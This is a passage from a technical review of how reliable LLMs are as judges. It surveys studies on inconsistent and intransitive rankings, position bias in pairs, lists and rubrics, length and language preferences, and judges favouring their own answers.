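| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
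| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

The other six judges were Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, two smaller Qwen3 models and three DeepSeek models. On the hard questions, between 38.8% and 46.7% of their pairs were unstable.

Most of the changes counted by the second measure come from verdicts that flip when the answer order changes. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so the 25.0% of pairs that were unstable for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions account for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, unstable pairs account for 6.54 of 6.70 changes. Stable verdicts therefore rarely contradicted each other, although these totals may leave out some loops, because the closest order can settle an unstable pair in whichever direction fits best.

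Among the 13 judges, the more inconsistent ones tended to make more errors on two labelled test sets, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. Brocai and Becker found a weaker link for overall consistency, which correlated at 0.56 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking. That result covers only 12 combinations of judge and material and could be due to chance. Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart correlated at 0.90. One small judge, Gemma 3 4B, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs of school texts, yet its ranking was nearly as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which did so on 78%. Errors on close pairs tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while errors on clearly different pairs distort the whole ranking.

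### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested values specifically, which the tests above did not. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, they asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, one act was a driver deliberately running over a squirrel, and the other was a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for the rival team.

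Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote six blocks of pairs, using published scenarios, and arranged the blocks from the most to the least severe violations. They presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model's first output token, so random sampling could not affect the results.

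They then tested each set against three definitions of orderly choice:

- **Weak utility:** there is one order, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 50% on every pair.
- **High certainty:** there is one order, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 90% on every pair.
- **Random utility:** the model may hold several orders and draw one of them each time it chooses.

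Random utility is neither stricter nor looser than weak utility, as these examples with three options show.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no |

In the second row, the model always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses between A and C at random. No mixture of coherent orders can produce this, because every order in the mixture would have to put A above C. The third row is a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A mixture of coherent orders can produce this loop if the model uses ABC 40% of the time and BCA, CAB and CBA 20% of the time each.

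| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

These choices fit a single order 60% of the time, compared with 0.24% if the models had picked the winner of each pair at random. But the order was usually weak, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, swapping the two acts in a pair produced a different order or different violations of transitivity. In one block, the swap moved physical care from Grok's most serious wrong to its second least serious.

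### A clean order from pooled choices

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models satisfied both weak and random utility. The four pooled orders were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Most people in an earlier experiment had put the same two principles at the ends. Gemini's pooled choices satisfied random utility, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

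Averaging can create this appearance of order, as an example with two invented sets shows.

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | loop: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | loop: B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | order: A, B, C |

Both sets are circular, and neither fits a mixture of orders, but averaging them gives a non-circular order that the model followed in neither case. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. They report that the pooled orders of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those models' separate sets, but in their detailed results, GPT-5.2's pooled order is identical to its order in the fourth block, whichever act came first.

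The warning applies to the public constitution study, in which Sana and colleagues pooled GPT-5.2's rankings over 3,000 questions. The clear order of the five models doesn't show that GPT-5.2 ranked the answers coherently on each question. Tests within a question, such as GPT-5.2's repeated rankings, are better evidence. GPT-5.2 could also be checked for loops by having it compare the five answers in pairs, in both orders. This would take 20 calls per question, or 2,000 calls for 100 questions.

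A pooled ranking can still show which models GPT-5.2 preferred more often, even if the order varies between questions. But the pooled order need not match the order on any single question, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a standard that the judge applies every time.

Wasson and colleagues tested which acts models chose as worse, not how they graded other models' answers, so the results are also limited evidence about judging. A model that is inconsistent about whether cheating is worse than disloyalty might still reliably identify the more respectful of two replies. All five models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made their choices less orderly. The pooled order may partly reflect severity, because human raters had judged the physical-care violations worse than the loyalty violations in every block.

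### One unstable order or several stable ones

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that loops may also arise because a model combines several orders that are each coherent. They had seven open models make forced choices about which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life and which person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single order could not explain the overall pattern of choices, even when the researchers held the wording and answer order fixed.

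A statistical model with up to five orders often predicted unseen choices better than a model with one. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one order, which favored children and pregnant women, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five. But several orders don't always mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three orders for city populations, because some of those orders placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third.

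This seems to conflict with the moral-values study, where only 13 of 60 sets fitted any mixture of orders, but the tests differ. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit within one block and one presentation order, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether several orders predicted choices better than one. A mixture can predict choices better than a single order without fitting them exactly. If a judge switches between coherent standards, such as kindness and frankness, averaging its lists produces a compromise that it may never have applied.

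### Changing the instructions

A judge's ranking may also depend on the wording of its instructions. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had five open models judge 619 pairs of answers under six conditions, which combined both answer orders with three sets of criteria. Under the standard criteria, the judge had to choose the better or correct answer. Under the strict criteria, any material error should make an answer lose, and under the third set, the judge had to check facts and compliance before choosing.

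For many items, these changes should make no difference. For example, one task was to generate a password of eight characters, and only one of the two answers had eight. For other items, the strict version could reasonably change the verdict, since a useful answer with one error might beat a flawless but thin one only under the standard criteria. So a changed verdict doesn't always mean the judge is unreliable.

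Ba and colleagues estimate the risk that a panel's majority verdict is wrong, using sensitivity to altered conditions and two measures of uncertainty. They don't report how often verdicts changed overall. On LLMBar, the collection of misleading answers, the majority was wrong on 37.1% of all items but on 23.8% of the half with the lowest estimated risk. When the researchers compared a right verdict with a wrong one that had exactly the same votes, the wrong one had the higher risk score about 69% of the time, averaged over five collections. Agreement among judges therefore leaves out useful information about whether a verdict is likely to be right.

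In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges chose the same answer and the human voter chose the other. That item's sensitivity score was among the highest in the data. The score is a prediction from a fitted model, not a count of verdicts that changed. The method needs no correct answers, so researchers could use it on normative prompts to decide which questions to send to people, though Ba and colleagues tested it only on labeled data.

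### People contradict themselves too

Human judges were also inconsistent in the test by Feng and colleagues. Their verdicts were unstable on 33.2% of the hard pairs, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people and could be high even if each person had a coherent order.

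The same distinction applies to moral choices. Chawla and colleagues found that human answers to the car dilemmas also fitted a mixture of orders. The order that protected the vulnerable had the most weight, at 59%, and one that protected people of high status had 26%. These answers came from many people, and a group's combined choices can form a loop even if no member's choices do. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices, including moral ones, fitted transitive models that allow for random variation. They also cite evidence that presentation order and wording can reverse people's moral judgements. Human inconsistency is therefore a reason not to demand perfect consistency from a judge, but it doesn't show that a model's loops resemble a person's.

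A better argument for lists is that they may help a judge apply the same standard to every answer. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges changed their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had a judge write its criteria once per question and use them for every pair, unstable pairs fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent order fell by 11.0%. A judge that sees all the answers together may get some of the same benefit, since it can decide once how to weigh warmth against frankness. But Feng and colleagues did not test lists, and most of the inconsistency remained with fixed criteria.

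A forced order can still change the result of a close comparison, such as Soft Panel's narrow lead over Full, if the judge favours a certain style when answers are nearly tied. Brocai and Becker, who studied only pairs, point out that close comparisons will matter more as researchers rank models of similar quality.

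## Position bias in pairs and lists

In a November 2026 study of news summaries, four judges picked the better of two summaries, and their verdicts flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs when the summaries swapped places. Over thousands of questions, random ordering stops position from favouring any one model, but it doesn't make the ranking for a single question accurate.

### Swapping a pair

Wang, Li and colleagues showed early on, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, how much order can matter. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by changing the order of the answers.

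When a judge sees a pair in both orders and must choose a winner each time, there are four possible results:

| Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | prefers X in either order |
| Y | Y | prefers Y in either order |
| X | Y | chose the first answer both times |
| Y | X | chose the second answer both times |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in the last two rows. A high flip rate could come from chance, since a judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs. But random choices would produce the last two rows about equally often, so if one is much more common than the other, the judge favours a position.

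In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) also gave judges the same prompt three times without changing the order, to separate bias from chance. They tested 15 judges and concluded that random variation did not explain the position bias of the capable ones. The bias was stronger when the answers were closer in quality and had little to do with their length. The same judge could favour different positions on different tasks.

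Repeating a comparison without checking both orders can mislead. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a test in which two small OpenAI models compared the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The answers appeared in random order, so these differences may reflect both chance and position bias.

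GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict was answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan attributes to a preference for the first position. But the two answers came from different models, so a real preference for one model's answers could produce the same count. On average, it took about 11 verdicts for their majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Collecting 11 verdicts in one fixed order would reduce the effect of chance but not any position bias.

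### The summary next to the article

The 24% to 53% range comes from Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarised the same 200 Guardian science articles to about a tenth of their length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, which gave 1,200 swapped pairs per judge. The researchers ran the test once with the article before the summaries and once with the article after.

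| Judge | Article first: chose first summary twice | Article first: chose second summary twice | Article last: chose first summary twice | Article last: chose second summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the two summaries, and the second when the article came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A judge's preference for the first or second answer can therefore change with the prompt layout, and a test with one layout may not predict the preference with another.

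Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. The summaries were all very similar and about the same length, so the judges had little else to go on. But the pairs on which a judge changed its choice when the order was swapped were barely more similar in wording than the pairs on which it was consistent. The explanation may still be right, since similarly worded summaries can differ in quality, but the study had no human ratings to test this.

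### Which slot wins in a list

Five answers can be ordered in 120 ways, compared with two for a pair, so researchers usually shuffle each list and count how often the answer in each slot finishes first. With GPT-5.2 as the judge on the public constitution questions, first-place rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% across slots. If all the answers were equally good, a model always shown in the best slot would therefore finish first about 25% more often than one always shown in the worst.

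A judge can show no overall preference between the first and last positions even though order affects every ranking. This would happen if it favoured the first position on half the questions and the last position on the other half. To detect this, researchers have to show the judge the same answers in different orders and compare the rankings.

Shi and colleagues tested position bias in lists of three answers. They showed the judge each list in three orders, so that every answer came first once. Each time, they asked for the best answer rather than a full ranking, and they counted the judge as consistent only if it chose the same answer all three times. A judge choosing at random would be consistent on 11% of lists, compared with 50% of pairs, so a lower consistency rate for lists doesn't by itself mean that the judge has a stronger position bias. Their measure of which position the judge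 favors also groups the second and third slots together, so it can't detect a preference for the middle.

GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each of the 183,000 prompts in the Nectar dataset. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, GPT-4 tended to score the first and second answers in the list highest, and the researchers who built Nectar developed a method to counter this. They used the data to train a model, so any remaining bias would have affected what it learned. If position bias moves an answer from fifth place to first, four of the list's 21 pairwise preferences change.

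The direct lists that Wang, Zhang and Choi collected from GPT-4o were their most accurate format on MT-Bench and also the most sensitive to position. The two findings are compatible because accuracy was averaged over many lists in random order, so it already includes the mistakes that position caused. Even with a high average, a particular ranking could still change if the answers were presented in another order.

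### Single scores have positions too

Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from their order, but the prompt can contain other lists. Many judges receive a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5, and choose the description that fits best. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that this is a multiple-choice question, and that a judge may favour an option because of its position.

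One study tested six open models with ten orders of the five score descriptions. Five were rotations of the usual order (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1), and five were rotations of the reverse order. Every score appeared twice in every position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first position 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last, at 27.8% and 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time.

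The order of the rubric also affected which answer ranked first. Xu and colleagues ranked four models' answers to each prompt twice, once by average score over the ten rubric orders and once by average score over ten scorings in the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the material, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65 to 0.85.

Some of these changes may come from breaking ties rather than from position bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten readings in the usual order gave nearly the same whole number each time. The average over ten orders could be a fraction such as 3.7, which could separate answers that had tied. Tie-breaking would help explain why the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position.

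When a judge scores several qualities at once, the order of the qualities also affects the scores. Moving a quality to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect on the bias. Giving them worked examples of the lowest and highest scores reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders brought the scores closer to human ratings, but the gain was clear mainly for judges with a strong bias.

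### Four ways to order five answers

A researcher who asks a model to rank five answers can choose how many orders to present them in and how carefully to balance those orders. The table shows what each choice requires for one question and for 3,000, the number of questions in the public constitution study.

| Design | Orders used | Lists per question | Lists for 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
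| Random order | any one | 1 | 3,000 |
| Five rotations | ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC, EABCD | 5 | 15,000 |
| Balanced slots and neighbours | ABECD, BCADE, CDBEA, DECAB, EADBC, and the reverse of each | 10 | 30,000 |
| Every order | all | 120 | 360,000 |

Using one random order per question balances the answers' positions only over many questions. On any single question, some answers are still in positions that the bias helps.

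For each question, the five rotations put each answer in every slot once, but they don't balance which answer comes directly before which. B comes directly after A in four of the five lists, so if A is excellent and makes the next answer look worse by comparison, B is affected most. Researchers can reduce this problem without adding any lists by randomly assigning the models to the letters for each question.

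In the ten-list design, each answer appears in every slot twice and comes directly after every other answer twice. With five answers, no set of five lists can balance both slots and neighbours, so the minimum is ten lists. The ten rubric orders that Xu and colleagues used don't balance neighbours, because each score keeps the same neighbours when the list is rotated or reversed.

Using all 120 orders balances every effect of order, including those that depend on the positions of three or more answers. It takes 24 times as many runs as the rotations and, like any shuffling, does not correct a judge's preference for length or tone.

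Sana and colleagues used five random orders per question, which takes as many calls as five rotations but balances the slots less well. If the orders were independent, a given answer had a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never appearing first and a 4% chance of appearing once in every slot. The imbalance evens out over 3,000 questions, but rotations would have removed it from each question.

Tang and colleagues proposed permutation self-consistency in 2023. The method gives a model the same items in several random orders, has it rank them each time, and combines the rankings with the Kemeny-Young method.

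Later work suggests that a few orders may be enough. In the rubric experiments, ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain in correlation with human ratings that ten produced, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. These figures are for scores, and lists of answers may need more orders.

Other researchers have tried to remove position bias by changing how the model processes its input. Shi and colleagues note that such methods need access to the model's internals, which makes them impractical for closed models such as GPT-5.2.

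### Fair on average, unreliable on one question

Suppose a judge would choose the better of two answers 73% of the time if position had no effect. Suppose also that it has a strong position bias, so that when two answers are equally good it picks the first one 88% of the time. Under the standard model of such choices, it would perform as follows:

| Where the better answer stands | How often the judge chooses it |
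|---|---|
| First | 95% |
| Second | 27% |
| Random position, on average | 61% |
| With no position bias | 73% |

Showing the answers in random order keeps this judge from favoring either model on average, so two equally good models would each win half the time. But the bias still makes individual verdicts less accurate. The judge chooses the better answer only 61% of the time, compared with 73% for the same judge without the bias.

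Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals which verdicts depend on position. If the two verdicts are otherwise independent, this judge would choose the better answer both times in 26% of pairs and the worse answer both times in 3%. In the other 71%, the two verdicts would conflict. When they agreed, they would be right 88% of the time.

For comparing models on average, extra judge calls are usually better used on new questions, each with its answers in one random order, than on repeats of the same questions. The judge needs to see the answers in several orders, however, to choose the best answer to one prompt or to label it for training.

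### Allowing ties

Letting judges declare a tie did not generally make their verdicts more consistent, as it might if they fell back on position when they saw no difference. Zarei and colleagues repeated their test with an "Equal" option and counted any change between the two orders, including a change from a tie to a winner. The total rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference less often, but it often declared a tie in only one of the two orders, and its total rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

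DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its total rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Adding the option to declare a tie therefore affected its choices between the two summaries.

Having the judges write an analysis of the summaries before choosing one, and also letting them declare a tie, worked better. The researchers had the judges do this separately for consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Compared with judging the same four qualities without either change, this reduced the total by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations.

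Much of the improvement came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Their verdicts changed with the order most often for informativeness (a median of 42.7%), which requires deciding which facts matter most, and least often for fluency (4.0%).

Researchers could also allow ties in a ranked list, but this experiment tested only pairs. It had no human ratings, so the more consistent verdicts may not have been more accurate.

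### When bias looks like insensitivity

*OSCAR*, published in September 2026, shows that position bias also makes the judge-aware ranking method underestimate γ, its measure of how strongly each judge responds to quality. This happens even when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

For example, the invented judge above responds to quality as strongly as an unbiased judge that is right 73% of the time, but it chooses the better answer only 61% of the time because its preference for the first slot often outweighs the difference in quality. A model that ignores position therefore makes this judge look barely able to tell the two answers apart.

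*OSCAR* adds a term β for position:

P(the first answer wins) = σ(γ(s₁ − s₂) + β)

The scores s₁ and s₂ stand for the quality of the first and second answers, and σ is the same function as in the judge-aware method. A positive β means a bias towards the first slot. The full version also has terms for answer length and for whether the judge and a model belong to the same family.

Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share on which it picks the second. If a model leaves out position, its estimate of a judge's sensitivity for closely matched answers is approximately

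estimated γ = true γ × (1 − D²)

| First answer chosen when quality is equal | D | Estimated sensitivity as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

A slight bias therefore does little harm to the estimate, while a strong one can make a useful judge look almost worthless.

The researchers checked the formula on 18 judges. They estimated each judge's position bias on 594 questions and its sensitivity on 198 others, with and without a position term. For the 15 judges where the comparison was possible, the loss of sensitivity closely matched the prediction, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when they included the position term.

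Averaging the verdicts from both orders did not fully correct for position bias. The median estimate across the 15 judges was 93% of the corrected value, but Llama-4-Scout's was only 54%. Adding a position term does not make every judge useful either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of verdicts on swapped pairs, so its verdicts provided very little information about the answers, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the position term.

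The correction can change which judges a researcher keeps. In three of four collections, it changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. In one of those collections, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges.

Adding a position term also changed the MT-Bench ranking based on the judges' verdicts. GPT-4 moved from second to first, swapping places with Claude-v1, and the order of all six models then matched the order from 1,689 human votes. This is a modest improvement, since no other models changed places. The corrected scores also predicted individual human votes slightly better, reducing the prediction error (log loss) from 0.569 to 0.560. The gain was much larger for predicting the LLM judges' own verdicts, where the error fell by 14% to 23%.

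With several judges, ignoring position bias in the analysis can change the order of the models because it gives some judges too little weight. With a single judge and balanced orders, the bias mainly makes the gaps between models look smaller, so it would be unlikely to reverse GPT-5.2's ranking of the five models unless position affected some models' answers more than others. *OSCAR* covers only pairs. A version for lists of five would need a separate term for each slot and a record of the order of the answers in each list the judge saw.

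## Length, fluency and a judge's preference for its own writing

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had each of eight LLM judges rank eight anonymous answers to medical questions, including one it had written itself. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.2 places on average. Shuffling the list can't correct this preference, just as it can't correct a preference for length. To measure how much of either preference is bias, researchers have to hold the quality of the answers constant. When they do, the preference usually shrinks but doesn't always disappear.

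### Longer answers

A longer answer may win because it contains more, so a high win rate for long answers isn't enough to show verbosity bias. Dubois and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by estimating what a judge would have decided if both answers had been the same length. They worked on AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares models with a fixed reference model. In simplified form, the method fits

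P(model beats reference) = σ(q + λd)

Here q is the quality gap, d is the difference in length, λ is the effect of length on the verdict, and σ is the same function as in the judge-aware method. Setting d to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is 0.6 per 100 words. A model whose answer is 100 words longer than the reference wins 69% of the time, but at equal length it would win 55% of the time.

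The length correction treats any scoring advantage associated with length as bias. If longer answers are better because they cover more cases, the correction removes credit they deserve.

Researchers can also control length before the judging starts. In their study of news summaries, Zarei and colleagues first had judges compare the four models' original drafts, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. They then set a target of a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words and sent each summary back to the model that wrote it until the length was within 10% of the target. All but four of the 800 summaries reached that range. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

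Bias probably doesn't explain all of that 17-point drop. GLM-4.5-Air's typical first draft was 23% of the target length, and a summary that short must leave out facts readers would want. The study had no human ratings to show how often the longer drafts deserved to win.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human annotators, who judged 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On average, 12 judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. For overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally when the answers differed in length by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

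In a check of GPT-5.2's rankings, longer answers won 53.7% of pairs. People also favour longer answers, so comparing this rate with 50% doesn't show whether the model favours them more or less than human raters would.

Longer answers can rank much higher in a list. Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question from the same judge, controlling for position and for which model wrote each answer. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher in the list of eight. For doctor-patient conversations, the difference was 1.7 to 3.0 places.

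These figures don't separate length from content either. Ansari and colleagues cite a better test by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, who paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, so the extra length couldn't make the answers more helpful. Some judges still gave these answers high scores.

### English answers and familiar text

Translation changes an answer's wording while keeping its content, so it offers a cleaner test of whether a judge rewards form. Zhou and colleagues used exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. They showed judges a right answer and a wrong one, with one in English and the other in another language, and told the judges to ignore the language. They measured the bias as

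preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

For example, a judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a preference of 20 percentage points.

Most of the seven judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, their preferences varied. Aya Expanse almost always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured the answer in the language of the question.

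Judges may favour English because it is more familiar to them. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, tends to be low for text that resembles the model's training data. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. For the same difference in perplexity, the languages of the answers still affected the verdict, most clearly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

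The study may understate the role of familiarity. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual phrasing to measure perplexity fairly, and errors in the rewriting would weaken the correlation.

When both answers were in the same language, judges' accuracy fell more between English and other languages in psychology, business and economics than in maths and engineering. Normative prompts also depend on social and cultural context, so a judge that works well in English may need a separate check in other languages.

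### Ranking one's own answer

A judge that prefers its own answer may have written the better one, which is why the 2023 MT-Bench study couldn't establish self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models' ability to recognise their own news summaries correlated with how strongly they favoured them. Wataoka and colleagues later suggested a simpler explanation, that judges favour familiar text, which usually includes their own. They found that judges gave text with low perplexity higher ratings than people did.

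Ansari and colleagues controlled for quality by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. They took 620 questions from practising US physicians and had two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer all of them. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question, with names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

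A strong answer gets a good rank from everyone, so its quality cancels out. The table gives the published differences, along with average ranks derived from them and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other seven judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
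| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the middle. Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, so they must come first or second in its overall ranking. Claude Opus 5 looks only moderately biased, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so the difference between their ranking and its own could not have been much more than 1. The Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

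A judge's raw scores can hide a preference for its own answers that shows up in its rankings, because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and the other answers even lower ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers.

The test shows that judges rank their own answers differently than the rest of the panel does, but it doesn't show that the panel is right. A model that tends toward caution will write cautious answers and rank them highly, and those answers may sometimes be medically better. Physicians had not finished rating the answers when the study came out.

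### How much of the preference is earned

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative. A judge that votes for its own answer in such a case may be biased, or it may be unable to tell which answer is better, since a question that was too hard for it to answer may also be too hard for it to judge.

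The researchers therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge is only confused about which answer is better, it should choose the replacement about as often as it chose its own. The difference between the two rates measures how much the judge favors an answer because it wrote it. These are some of the results for AlpacaEval questions, where a majority of three other models decided which answer was better.

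| Judge | Preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answer half the time, but it chose other models' worse answers about as often, so it was close to guessing. Across all nine datasets and 16 models, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant after this comparison.

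Among the Qwen models, the larger ones made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but authorship explained more of those mistakes. This fits *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), it found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

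The trend in the table could also reflect differences in answer quality. The replacement answers also lost to the alternative, but they may have lost by more. When a strong model's answer fails, it is often nearly right, so a 32B judge could have been right to prefer its own inferior answer to a weaker model's.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones measures self-preference more directly. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a judge with either itself or a related model. In nine, the judge favoured the paired model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points relative to people and unrelated judges. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own answers by 10 points, marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

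Some careful tests have found no sign that judges prefer their own writing. In the study of news summaries, GPT-OSS-120b gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 points of the one the other judges gave them, while judges differed by as much as 15.5 points on the win rates of models they had no connection with. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from the judges' scores and found no significant preference for any of three model families.

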